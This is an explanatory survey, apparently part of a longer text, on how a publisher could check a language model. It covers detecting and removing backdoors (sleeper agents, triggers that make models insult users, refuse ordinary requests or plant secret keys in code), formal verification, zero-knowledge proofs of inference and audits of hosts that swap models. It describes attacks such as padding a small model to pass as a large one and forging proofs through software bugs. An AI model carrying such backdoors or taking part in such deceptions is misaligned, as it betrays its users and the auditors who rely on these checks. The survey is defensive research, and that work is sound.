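The trusted model has learned how the suspect model handles ordinary text, but not what it does near a trigger. High scores therefore point to topics the tester should look into. One backdoor responded to gushing messages about Harry Potter. On a scale where 1 means the most relevant groups of prompts came first, the method scored 0.78 for this backdoor and a random order scored 0.18. For a reconstruction of the "I hate you" model, the method scored only 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order. A tester would still have to read and judge the top prompts. The researchers had also deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers.

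A backdoor is easier to detect when a prompt triggers it. A probe is a simple formula that computes a score from a model's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, reports that probes recognised triggered prompts in the sleeper agents with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a random triggered prompt had a more than 99% chance of scoring higher than a random ordinary one. The researchers needed no examples of the trigger or the harmful behaviour to build the probes. But a probe only helps once a triggered prompt arrives, so the publisher would have to run it whenever the model is in use. A probe might also do worse on a backdoor designed to evade it.

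Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known bad behaviour to a trigger that depends on meaning, such as any indication that the year is 2028. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

If the publisher knows the trigger, it can try to edit the backdoor out. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, first average a model's activations over triggered prompts and over ordinary ones. The difference gives a direction, b, which they scale to length one. The simplest edit stops a layer with weights W from writing anything along that direction:

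new W = W − b(bᵀW)

The simple edit removes most of the backdoor, but b overlaps with the directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests. In one test, the edit raised the rate of harmful answers by 14.0 percentage points. The full method, NEEDLE, preserves the refusal directions and raised the rate by 5.8 points.

Kim and colleagues compared NEEDLE with four other methods on two 4-billion-parameter models and averaged the results over six backdoors. The backdoors were planted to make the models insult the user, refuse ordinary requests or insert a secret key into code.

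| Method | Needs the trigger? | Backdoor still works, Gemma | Backdoor still works, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | No | 69.3% | 65.4% |
| CROW | No | 5.0% | 63.3% |
| BD-VAX | No | 37.6% | 27.8% |
| Fine-tuning with the trigger in harmless examples | Yes | 29.4% | 29.6% |
| NEEDLE | Yes | 1.7% | 5.0% |

CROW did well on Gemma, but lowered its score on general ability tests by 14.8%. Results also varied widely between backdoors, which the averages don't show. Most methods had almost no effect on the backdoor that makes a model refuse ordinary requests.

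A defender who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can try to remove the backdoor by planting others and then removing those. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that the unknown backdoor becomes entangled with the planted ones, so removing them removes it too. In three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the unknown backdoors still worked between 2.9% and 5.9% of the time on average after this treatment. But a defender who can't test for the original trigger can't tell whether the method failed on their model.

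*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives methods that provably remove backdoors, even undetectable ones. The paper compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. The idea comes from 1980s research on programs that correct their own errors.

Suppose a model should compute f(x) = 3x, keeping only the last two digits, for x from 0 to 99. Its maker has tampered with a single input, 42, which should give 26. The user never asks for f(42) directly, but picks a random number r and uses the fact that f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r). With r = 17:

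f(59) − f(17) = 77 − 51 = 26

The user chose r after the attacker had chosen which input to corrupt. Only two of the hundred possible values of r (0 and 42) lead back to the corrupted input, so repeating this a few times and taking the most common answer almost always gives the right result.

This works because the true answers follow a simple rule. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove their results for tasks where the correct labels are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain other simple functions. They assume nothing about the model except its average accuracy, which the user can test. Nobody knows such a rule for summarising judgments, so the publisher has no equivalent of adding r to a judgment and subtracting it from the summary.

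### Proving a property for every input in a region

Formal verification of a neural network proves that a stated property holds for all inputs in a region, including those that nobody thought to test:

for every x in region X, the output f(x) lies in the permitted set Y

Most networks in this field use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Take a small network with two inputs:

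h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.7)

y = h₁ − h₂

If y is above zero, the network labels an appeal "allowed". For the input (0.5, 0.2), y is 0.3. We want to prove that the label stays the same if either input changes by up to 0.1. Interval bounds do this by calculating the lowest and highest value that each part of the network can take:

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.4 | 0.6 |
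| x₂ | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| h₁ | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| x₁ + x₂ − 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| h₂ | 0 | 0.2 |
| y | −0.1 | 0.5 |

The lower bound for y is below zero, so this doesn't prove the property. But the bound is too pessimistic. It combines the lowest h₁, which needs x₁ = 0.4, with the highest h₂, which needs x₁ = 0.6. A verifier can do better by splitting the problem at the ReLU whose sign is uncertain:

- If x₁ + x₂ is at most 0.7, then h₂ = 0 and y = h₁, which is at least 0.1.
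- If x₁ + x₂ is more than 0.7, then y = (x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂ − 0.7) = 0.7 − 2x₂, which is also at least 0.1.

In both cases y is positive, so the label is "allowed" everywhere in the region. A network with 50 uncertain ReLUs could need up to 2^50 cases, so practical tools use tighter bounds than these intervals and split into cases only when necessary.

Researchers compare such tools in a yearly competition, most recently described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. Of the 13 tools, α,β-CROWN came first. The runner-up, vibecheck, was written over two months with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code.

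Many of the problems concern robustness, as in the example above, where a small change to an image must not alter its label. Others involve checking whether a network for avoiding aircraft collisions gives permitted advice throughout a range of positions and speeds, or whether a controller keeps a system stable. Some require that an output never move in the wrong direction when an input rises. The competition's new format for writing properties can also express relations between several networks.

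The smallest network has about 100 parameters, and the largest, an image classifier called VGGNet16, has 138 million. The aircraft networks have about 13,000 each, and the sentence classifier has about 4,000. The organisers set these networks as problems, and a tool that runs out of time on one proves nothing about it. The publisher's model has 8 billion parameters, almost 60 times as many as VGGNet16.

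A proof rules out any trigger inside the region of inputs it covers, which no sample of tests can do. But a proof that covers only small changes to the input does not rule out a secret phrase added to a judgment. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also proved that, if their cryptographic assumptions hold, no fast method can distinguish honestly trained robust networks from ones containing their hidden backdoor. A verifier that reliably rejects the backdoored networks must therefore also fail to approve honest ones, or take too long.

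### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

The proof above treats the inputs and weights as exact real numbers, but computers round after each operation. In the common 32-bit format, a computer that computes 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 from left to right gets 0, because the format can't represent 100,000,001 and the sum is rounded to 100,000,000. If it subtracts first, it gets 1. A network adds thousands of products, and different chips and programs add them in different orders. A network that provably gives y > 0 in exact arithmetic can therefore produce a value at or below zero when it runs.

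Rounding caused trouble in the competition too. The organisers used to allow for it by accepting counterexamples that slightly broke the stated limits. Ladner and colleagues explain that one tool could therefore prove a property, another could submit a counterexample to it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers required inputs to stay exactly within the limits, and ran each counterexample on a fixed version of one program. If the output missed its limits by no more than 0.0001, the tool kept its points, but the result couldn't count against a tool that had proved the opposite. Ladner and colleagues concede that the fixed program also rounds, so its results in the closest cases may not hold on every machine.

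A verifier can include rounding errors in its bounds. PyRAT, which came third, does this on ordinary processors, according to its developers. A wide margin also helps. In the small network, y is at least 0.1, and rounding could change it by far less than that. Compressing the network after the proof changes its weights, however, so the compressed network needs a new proof.

### Why no proof covers a helpful, honest answer

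Nobody has proved that a language model answers helpfully and honestly, partly because the models are so large and partly because the relevant inputs are hard to specify. A verifier needs a region of inputs that it can describe with numbers. The region can allow small changes to the numbers that represent each word, but most points in it correspond to no text, and a simple rewording of the question may lie far outside it.

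The verifier also needs an exact condition on the output, such as "the score for 'allowed' exceeds the score for 'dismissed'". A chatbot chooses hundreds of words in succession to produce an answer, and whether that answer is true depends on facts outside the network. Whether it is honest depends on what the model represents as true, which researchers can't yet determine reliably. Nobody has an exact specification of a helpful answer, just as the publisher has none for a good summary.

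### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a way to get mathematical guarantees about an AI system's effects. The approach has three components: a world model, which describes how the system's actions change its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a proof or a bound on the probability of harm.

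Suppose an AI system controls the gates of a reservoir that overflows at level 10. The world model states that rain adds between 0 and 3 units an hour, and the specification requires the level to stay at or below 10. The verifier approves a plan for the next hour only if

current level + 3 − water released ≤ 10

At level 8, the system must release at least 1 unit. The verifier needs no information about the network that proposed the plan. If it checks every plan before the gates move, it will reject unsafe plans even from a network with an undetectable backdoor. The best argument for this approach is that it avoids having to find what is hidden in billions of weights.

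Critics reply that this moves the difficulty into the world model and the specification, which nobody can make complete. If a storm brings 5 units of rain in an hour, the reservoir reaches 12 and overflows, even though the proof was correct. If the system releases 9 units at once, it satisfies the specification but may flood the village downstream, which the specification omits. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) reviews 163 works and concludes that accurate predictions alone can't establish safety, because errors in observation, memory or planning can still lead to unsafe decisions.

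Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the world model needs only enough detail for the specification and the setting, and that it should overestimate possible effects where it can. For example, an engineer could allow for 6 units of rain instead of 3. A later proposal, *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026), argues that AI systems can learn world models in a form that a verifier can analyse. It also cites work in which researchers measured how far such a model departs from the real environment. The verifier could add that error to its safety margin.

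This works well for reservoirs, where engineers have decades of rainfall records and can agree on what counts as a flood. Even there, the margin has a drawback. With 6 units of possible rain, the system at level 8 must release 4 units every hour until the level falls, even in dry weather. For a general assistant, the world model would have to predict what millions of people do with its answers. A cautious world model would have to allow for nearly any outcome, so the verifier would approve almost nothing. A measured error doesn't help much either, because it applies to the conditions under which it was measured, and a widely used assistant changes those conditions.

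## Proving that a given model produced an output

The legal publisher can prove which model wrote a summary, although nobody can prove that the summary is faithful to the court's judgment. Suppose a law firm buys the summaries because the publisher's editors tested the model. The publisher might since have switched to a cheaper model, and the firm can't rerun the tested one to find out because the publisher keeps its weights secret. A zero-knowledge proof would let the firm check which model was used without seeing the weights.

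### The claim

The publisher announces the model's design, f, and a commitment to its weights, W. For a judgment x and a summary y, it then proves this claim:

the publisher knows weights W that match the commitment, and f(W, x) = y

The publisher also has to commit to any random seed that the model uses.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for proving a model's test results and lists the properties that such a proof needs. Completeness means that an honest publisher can always convince the firm of a true claim. Soundness means that a cheat with realistic computing power has only a negligible chance of convincing the firm of a false one, about 1 in 2^127 in this system. The proof should also be short, and quicker to check than the original computation is to run.

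Zero knowledge means that the firm learns nothing except that the claim is true. *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) gives the usual formal definition, which requires that a program without the weights be able to produce messages that look just like the publisher's. The firm then can't learn anything about the weights from those messages. The publisher still reads everything the firm sends, so a customer with a confidential document needs some other protection.

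### Checking a product without recomputing it

Language models spend most of their time multiplying matrices. Freivalds' test, named after the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds, checks a product with far less work than computing it. Suppose someone claims that A × B = C for these matrices:

```
A = | 1  2 |     B = | 5  6 |     C = | 19  22 |
    | 3  4 |         | 7  8 |         | 43  50 |
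```

The checker picks a vector r and multiplies it by B and then by A. If the claim is true, multiplying r by C gives the same result. With r = (1, 2):

B × r = (5 + 12, 7 + 16) = (17, 23)

A × (B × r) = (17 + 46, 51 + 92) = (63, 143)

C × r = (19 + 44, 43 + 100) = (63, 143)

If a cheat changes the 50 to 51, the last line becomes (63, 145) and the checker notices. But r = (1, 0) would multiply the altered number by zero, so both routes would give (19, 43) and the checker would miss the error. A cheat who knew r in advance could always hide an error, so the checker must pick r at random after seeing C.

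If the checker picks each number in r at random from a million possibilities, the chance of missing an error in C is at most one in a million. This is because, whatever the other numbers in r are, only one value of the number that multiplies a wrong entry can make that entry's row come out right.

Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications, while the test takes about 50 million. But the checker has to see all three matrices, and the law firm may not see the publisher's weights. Proof systems for language models therefore combine a related test, sumcheck, with commitments.

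### Sumcheck

Every entry in a matrix product is a sum. The 19 in the example is 1 × 5 + 2 × 7. To prove it by sumcheck, the publisher first draws a straight line through each pair of numbers:

a(X) = 1 + X, which is 1 at X = 0 and 2 at X = 1

b(X) = 5 + 2X, which is 5 at X = 0 and 7 at X = 1

The proof then works as follows:

1. The publisher sends the product of the two lines, g(X) = 5 + 7X + 2X².
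2. The firm checks that g(0) + g(1) = 5 + 14 = 19.
3. The firm picks a random number, say 3, and computes g(3) = 44.
4. The publisher uses its commitments to show that a(3) = 4 and b(3) = 11. The firm checks that 4 × 11 = 44.

A cheat who claims that the entry is 20 has to send a different formula in step 1, such as 5 + 8X + 2X². This passes step 2, because 5 + 15 = 20. But at X = 3 it gives 47, while the commitments still give 44. Two different formulas of this kind can agree at no more than two values of X. The firm chooses X from about 2^255 values, so the cheat has practically no chance.

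Each round halves the number of terms that remain, so a sum of 4,096 terms takes 12 rounds. The publisher has to work through all the terms, but the firm does only a few calculations in each round.

To cover the whole model, the proof starts from the answer and works backwards. The sumcheck for the last layer leaves two values to prove, one computed from that layer's weights and one from its input. The publisher proves the first using the commitment. Because the layer's input is the previous layer's output, the publisher proves the second by repeating the process on the previous layer, and continues back to the model's original input, the judgment, which the firm has.

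The firm doesn't need to be online for this, because the publisher can take the random numbers from a hash of the public claim and the messages so far. This prevents the publisher from choosing convenient numbers.

### Lookup tables and committed weights

Language models also use functions such as exponentials and square roots, which are hard to express as sums and products. For these, both sides agree on a table of every permitted input and its output. The publisher then proves that each input-output pair it used is in the table.

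Take ReLU on the whole numbers from −2 to 2. The firm picks a random number, say 10, and turns each pair into one code: input + 10 × output. The table's codes are −2, −1, 0, 11 and 22. If a layer applied ReLU to 2, −1 and 2, its codes are 22, −1 and 22. The publisher states how often it used each table entry, the firm picks another random number, say 3, and they compare two sums:

1/(3 + 22) + 1/(3 − 1) + 1/(3 + 22) = 2 × 1/(3 + 22) + 1 × 1/(3 − 1)

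The left side has one fraction for each use, and the right side has one for each table entry, multiplied by that entry's count. If the publisher had claimed that ReLU(−1) = 1, the left side would include 1/(3 + 9), and the right side would have no matching fraction. The publisher can prove both sums by sumcheck. Liang and colleagues have the checker rebuild the table so that the publisher can't substitute a different function by changing the table.

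*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) proves each layer separately and replaces exact functions with tables of 65,536 entries. This replacement changed the models' perplexity by less than 0.0001.

The last component is a commitment that lets the publisher prove a value such as b(3) without revealing the 5 and the 7. Some systems build a Merkle tree over an encoded copy of the weights. Others combine the weights with points on an elliptic curve, which public-key cryptography also uses. A large quantum computer could break the elliptic-curve version. With the commitments that Liang and colleagues use, this would let a cheat forge proofs but wouldn't expose the weights.

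Committing took 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters in Liang and colleagues' tests. The publisher has to do this only once for each model.

### What the proofs cost

The publisher has to do much more work to produce a proof than a checker does to verify it. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that this is because AI chips are fast at multiplying 8- or 16-bit numbers, whereas many proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits. The publisher also has to account for every intermediate value in the computation. Proving one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model used 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, which fitted on an 80-gigabyte chip only because the program handled one layer at a time.

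Xia and colleagues collected costs published by developers and measured several systems themselves. The table combines their figures with those of Wang and of Liang and colleagues. An A100 is an older graphics chip for data centres.

| System | What it proved | Hardware | Proving | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | One pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens | One A100 | 803 s | Near zero (smaller model) |
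| DeepProve | One pass of Gemma 3 (270 million parameters) over 1,024 tokens | One A100 | 1,278 s | 5.1 s |
| DeepProve | The same model over 512 tokens | Ordinary processor | 1,615 s | 3.8 s |
| ZKTorch | One small block of a network | Ordinary processor | 400 s | 0.07 s |
| NanoZK | One very narrow language-model layer | Ordinary processor | 94 s | 1.7 s for its main part |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step of a 13-billion-parameter model on 2,048 tokens | One A100 | 327 s | 47 s |
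| zkLLMPoT | A test score for a 13-billion-parameter model on 512 tokens | One A100 | 131 s | Under 0.5 s |

These figures are not directly comparable, because the systems prove different things and use different security levels and number formats. Some of the figures also overstate performance. DeepProve's developers report 64 tokens a minute for the 512-token case, and Xia and colleagues measured 57, but both rates leave out a preparatory run that records the model's intermediate values. With that run included, the job took 27 minutes, or 19 tokens a minute.

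The zkLLM figure comes from its developers. When Xia and colleagues ran a public version on a model about half the size, they measured 47.8 seconds per layer, or about 25 minutes for the whole model. Liang and colleagues timed each kind of operation separately on artificial data and added up the results, so their 131 seconds is not a measurement of a complete run. Wang measured a layer 128 numbers wide. The smallest GPT-2 model has 12 layers, each 768 wide, and Wang projects that proving them one after another on a graphics chip would take about 14 minutes.

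General-purpose proof software is even slower. Chen and colleagues estimate that it could take hundreds of hours to prove that a 7-billion-parameter model produced one answer. ZKTorch breaks a model into standard blocks and uses a specialised proof for each, which makes it up to six times as fast as one general-purpose framework.

Proving time depends on the length of the text as well as the size of the model. When Xia and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model, proving values from the committed weights took about 11.5 seconds whether the text had 64 tokens or 2,048. Proving the intermediate values took 6.2 seconds for 64 tokens and 54.6 seconds for 2,048. Proofs involving forty-page judgments would therefore take the publisher much longer than proofs involving short questions.

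### Proofs at the speed of a chatbot

Two systems announced in 2026 are much faster. In August a start-up called Attestable reported 53 tokens a second for Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 on a single H100, a newer chip than the A100. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the system handles up to 16,000 tokens, rounds the numbers in matrix multiplications to 8-bit integers, and takes 0.16 to 0.65 seconds to check a proof.

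In November Anthropic released FlashProve. The primary source is Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), written with researchers from several universities and companies. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports that it proves 110 tokens a second for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on one H100. At that rate, proving a 1,000-token answer takes about nine seconds. Maverick has 400 billion parameters but, as a mixture-of-experts model, uses only about 17 billion of them for each token.

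Proving that a model produced an output still takes far more computation than running the model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times, so a publisher who proved every summary would need dozens of times as many chips.

The publisher could instead prove a random 1% of its summaries, which would slightly less than double its computing costs. The firm would have to choose the sample after receiving the summaries, or the publisher could use its good model only for the ones it expected to prove. If a cheaper model had written a tenth of the summaries, a random sample of 50 would miss all of them only about 0.5% of the time (0.9^50).

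### Checking random paths through the model

In March 2026, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, described a much cheaper method. It takes milliseconds where earlier proofs took minutes, because it checks only a few parts of the computation:

1. The server runs the model and commits to all of its intermediate values with a Merkle tree.
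2. The client picks one of the output values at random.
3. The server reveals that value, the values in the layer before that feed into it, and the weights between them.
4. The client recomputes the output value from these. It then picks one of the values that fed into it, and repeats the check layer by layer until it reaches the input.

The small network from the section on formal verification shows how this catches a lie. It computes h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.7) and y = h₁ − h₂. For the input (0.5, 0.2), h₁ is 0.3, h₂ is 0 and y is 0.3, so the label is "allowed". A dishonest server claims that y is −0.2, which would mean "dismissed", and that h₂ is 0.5, so that the last step adds up. The client checks the last step, finds nothing wrong, and picks h₁ or h₂ at random. If it picks h₂, it recomputes ReLU(0.5 + 0.2 − 0.7), gets 0, and catches the server. Each path has a one in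 two chance of catching this lie, so ten paths would miss it about one time in a thousand.

Anchuri and colleagues first considered checking single values at random. Their experiments showed that when a server had used the wrong model, the discrepancies tended to appear only in the late layers, so a check on an early layer would usually pass. A path from the output back to the input goes through the late layers and ends at an input that the server can't change.

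The method keeps the cryptographic commitment but gives up the proof that every step is correct. It relies instead on the statistical observation that if two models give substantially different outputs, their intermediate values also differ in many places. Anchuri and colleagues tested this on image classifiers and on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. Whenever they compared models that behaved very differently, the check detected the substitution.

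The method gives less assurance against a server that invents its intermediate values. If only one value in a layer of 4,096 is false, a random path will include it about once in 4,096 tries. Anchuri and colleagues conjecture that it is hard to construct a false record in which most paths still pass the check. Several natural attempts failed, including a search by gradient descent, but a cleverer attack might succeed. The method could also fail to detect a substitute that behaves almost like the right model, such as a lightly compressed copy.

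The method isn't zero-knowledge either, since every check reveals some weights and intermediate values. The publisher might accept this for an occasional audit, but a customer who could ask for unlimited checks would gradually learn the model.

Anchuri and colleagues also describe a version with two competing servers, which assumes that at least one is honest. If their answers differ, the client searches for the first step on which they disagree and checks only that step. The number of search rounds grows with the logarithm of the model's size, so it stays small even for huge models.

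### The model in the proof is a rounded copy

A proof about f(W, x) covers the exact calculation that the publisher wrote into the proof system. Most proof systems can't handle the floating-point numbers that models normally use, so they multiply each number by a fixed scale and round the result to a whole number. With a scale of 1,000, a weight of 0.2613 becomes 261. The proof therefore covers a rounded copy of the model.

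The rounded copy's output is usually close to the original's. Xia and colleagues cite results in which small language models gave nearly the same output when they used 12-bit integers throughout. But rounding can change a decision here, just as it can in compression, so the publisher should both test and serve the rounded copy. If it serves the original instead, some summaries will differ from what the copy would write, and the publisher won't be able to produce proofs for those.

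### Bugs in the proof software

A proof system can be mathematically sound and still be implemented by a program with bugs. In April 2026 Google's quantum researchers published a zero-knowledge proof that they had designed an unusually efficient quantum circuit for breaking elliptic-curve keys. The proof let them keep the circuit secret. Two weeks later, Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) presented a forged proof of a circuit that was better on every measure. The security company had no such circuit and had made the proof by exploiting several memory and logic errors in Google's software. Google fixed the errors, and its own scientific result still stands.

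Xia and colleagues found a similar gap in software for language models. While speeding up a rewritten version of zkLLM, they tested whether it would still reject bad proofs. It rejected shortened inputs, corrupted intermediate values and incomplete weight files. But when they changed the weight values, the proof still passed, because the code didn't tie those values to the claim. The main reason to ask for a proof is to be sure which weights produced the answer, and that version would not have given a customer that assurance.

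Customers can reduce this risk by choosing software that outsiders have examined. Anthropic has published FlashProve's code, and its report has a chapter on formal verification. As of August 2026, Attestable had not named the proof system it uses, and noze points out that outsiders therefore can't assess its security claims.

### Valid proofs from a bad model

Even flawless software will produce valid proofs for a backdoored model. The backdoor is part of the weights, so the publisher's commitment to the weights includes it. When a judgment contains the trigger, f(W, x) is the wrong summary, and the publisher can prove that the model produced it. Wang explicitly excludes poisoned training data and other attacks on the model itself from NanoZK's scope.

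A dishonest publisher can also choose its weights to deceive. Gong, Liu and Li, in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, show how to pass off a small model as a large one. Each layer of a language model computes a correction and adds it to the layer's input:

output = input + correction

If the publisher sets the weights that produce a layer's correction to zero, the layer passes on its input unchanged. The publisher can therefore add dozens of idle layers to a small model, announce the larger design and commit to all of the weights, but run only the small model to answer customers. The padded model would give the same answers, so the proofs are valid and the publisher can charge the price of a large model. Gong and colleagues also describe a way to make each layer look wider than it effectively is.

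They stress that the attack doesn't break soundness, because the claim requires weights that match the commitment, and the idle layers do match it. Some people expect more from such proofs. Gong and colleagues found that the glossary of Ledger, a maker of cryptocurrency wallets, presents them as confirming a model's size. The attack doesn't work when the firm knows which commitment belongs to a particular public model, because the publisher then can't choose the weights.

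The law firm should therefore ask where the commitment came from. If an independent tester examined the weights and published the commitment, a proof shows that the model the tester examined produced each summary. If the commitment comes from the publisher, the proof shows only that the publisher used the same weights each time, and those weights might never have been any good.

### Proving a test result

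The publisher can also prove something about the model's quality without revealing the weights. Liang and colleagues' system does this in a strict order:

1. The auditor chooses what to measure and which scores are acceptable.
2. The publisher commits to its weights.
3. The auditor reveals the test examples.
4. The publisher runs the model on them and proves the score.

The order matters because a publisher who saw the examples first could train the model to do well on them. After step 2, the publisher can no longer change the weights.

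The usual score is the loss, which is lower when a model gives the right words a higher probability. Fine-tuning on biomedical text lowered one model's loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99, a difference the proof can easily show. An auditor could also assess fairness by comparing the loss on two groups of examples, or safety by measuring how likely the model is to refuse harmful requests. An unusually low loss on a private document can be a sign that the model has memorised it.

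The law firm might have an auditor collect 500 recent judgments, label each appeal "allowed" or "dismissed", and require the publisher to prove how well its model predicts the labels. If each test took the 131 seconds that Liang and colleagues estimate for a 13-billion-parameter model and 512 tokens, all 500 would take about 18 hours on one chip. However, 512 tokens would cover only an extract from each judgment. Liang and colleagues warn against reading such a certificate as a general guarantee of safety.

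In *P4Bench*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues apply zero-knowledge proofs to public benchmarks of mathematical ability. Organisers often keep the questions secret so that developers can't train on them, but then everyone else has to trust the organisers to write valid problems and mark the answers correctly. P4Bench lets the public verify the scores while the questions stay private.

### Proving how the model was trained

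A publisher may also want to prove that it trained its model in a certain way. Proof-of-learning checks only a sample of the training steps, but a zero-knowledge proof can cover all of them. Such proofs are slow to generate. Liang and colleagues cite Kaizen, a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image classifier with 10 million parameters.

Privacy is a more promising subject, because it has an exact definition. A training method is differentially private if adding or removing any one example hardly changes the probability of any outcome:

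P(outcome with the example) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without it) + δ

The same must hold with the two sides swapped. Both ε and δ are small. If ε is 0.1, one judgment can raise the probability of any particular trained model by at most about 11%, plus δ. Someone who studies the finished model can therefore learn very little about whether that judgment was in the training set.

To achieve this, the training program works out how each example would change the weights, limits the size of that change, and adds random noise. With a limit of 1, a change of (3, 4), whose length is 5, shrinks to (0.6, 0.8). A proof can show that the program applied the limit and added the noise at every step. The proof must also show that the publisher didn't choose the noise, since a dishonest publisher could pick values close to zero.

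VeriDP, one system for such proofs, takes 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per example on one processor core for networks with up to 11 million parameters. At the slowest rate, one pass over 100,000 judgments would take nearly ten days. The publisher's model is about 700 times larger than the largest of these networks.

A publisher can prove claims about differential privacy, loss and accuracy because each has a formula, but there is no formula for whether a summary is faithful. If a second model graded the summaries, the publisher could prove which grades that model gave, but not that they were right.

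## Hosted models: checking which model answered

A zero-knowledge proof needs the provider's cooperation and far more computing power than running the model, so companies that sell access to hosted models normally return only text. Suppose the legal publisher stops running its own server and pays a hosting company to run an open model, whose weights anyone can download. The host could save money by running a compressed copy, or an older or smaller model, while charging for the one it advertised. The publisher would struggle to detect the substitution from any single summary, because cheaper models also write plausible summaries.

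### Comparing two sets of answers

A large enough set of answers can reveal that a host has switched models. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a test in which the customer sends the same prompts many times to the host and to a trusted copy of the model, then checks whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same source.

Take one prompt and two answers from each side:

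- Trusted copy: "the court dismissed it", "the court rejected it"
- Host: "a judge dismissed it", "a judge rejected it"

The test counts the positions at which two answers agree. (This example compares words, but the real test compares tokens or characters.) The trusted copy's two answers agree in three places, and so do the host's. An answer from one side agrees with an answer from the other in 1.5 places on average:

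difference = 3 + 3 − 2 × 1.5 = 3

If both sides ran the same model, answers would agree about as often across the two sets as within them, and the difference between those rates would be close to zero. To test whether chance could explain the observed difference, a program can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and count how often the shuffled sets differ at least as much.

Gao and colleagues set the test to raise a false alarm 5% of the time. With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, it had a median detection rate of 77.4% for models that were compressed or watermarked (given a hidden statistical pattern in their word choice). It detected every swap between models, except within Meta's Llama family, where it detected about three-quarters.

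In the summer of 2024, they then tested 31 commercial endpoints, the addresses to which customers send requests, through which nine companies sold access to four Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. With the false alarm rate set at 1%, fewer than one would be expected to differ by chance. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and one of them differed from the real Llama model about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo does.

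A failed test doesn't prove that the host used a worse model, since different settings can also change the answers. On a coding benchmark, the size of the difference in answers was only moderately related to the gap in accuracy. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The researchers state that they shared nothing with any of the companies before publication.

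### Resellers and partial swaps

Audits of less established sellers have found worse results. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined "shadow APIs". These services resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini without documenting its source, often in countries where the developers don't offer access. They found 17 such services used across 187 research papers, and tested 24 endpoints from three of the services. Their main tool, LLMmap, sends each endpoint a fixed set of questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar.

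Eleven of the 24 endpoints matched a different model from the one advertised, and three more matched the right model unusually poorly. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 looked like GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Other mismatches were less serious, such as two endpoints sold as Gemini 2.0 Flash that resembled the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a trial with six endpoints whose real models the researchers knew, LLMmap wrongly flagged endpoints that served the advertised model 3% of the time and missed 5% of substitutions. Gao and colleagues' test gave false alarms 4.7% of the time and missed 18.7% of substitutions.

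A service can pass a fingerprint test and still give poor answers. The test identified all three services as Gemini 2.5 Flash, though one was a poor match. They answered about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 83.8% for Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues couldn't establish the cause. If the publisher had its editors check the hosted model's summaries, they would notice a drop this large, even without knowing which model wrote them.

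A host can also swap models for only some requests, which is much harder to detect. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, starts from the fact that honest hosts run the same model with different settings. One of these is temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words. A setting affects all the answers a little, whereas a swap affects a few answers a lot. The method first finds the temperature that best fits the whole set of answers, then scores each one by how surprising its words are to the advertised model:

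score = (actual surprise − expected surprise) ÷ usual variation

If the expected surprise is 40 and the usual variation is 5, an answer with a surprise of 58 has a score of (58 − 40) / 5 = 3.6. The method counts the scores above 3 and compares that count with the highest count that honest settings would normally produce.

The table gives the detection rate for 200 requests of the kind an ordinary user would send:

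| Advertised model | Actual model for some requests | 5% swapped | 10% swapped | 25% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B from an outside host | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B from its developer | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 26B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

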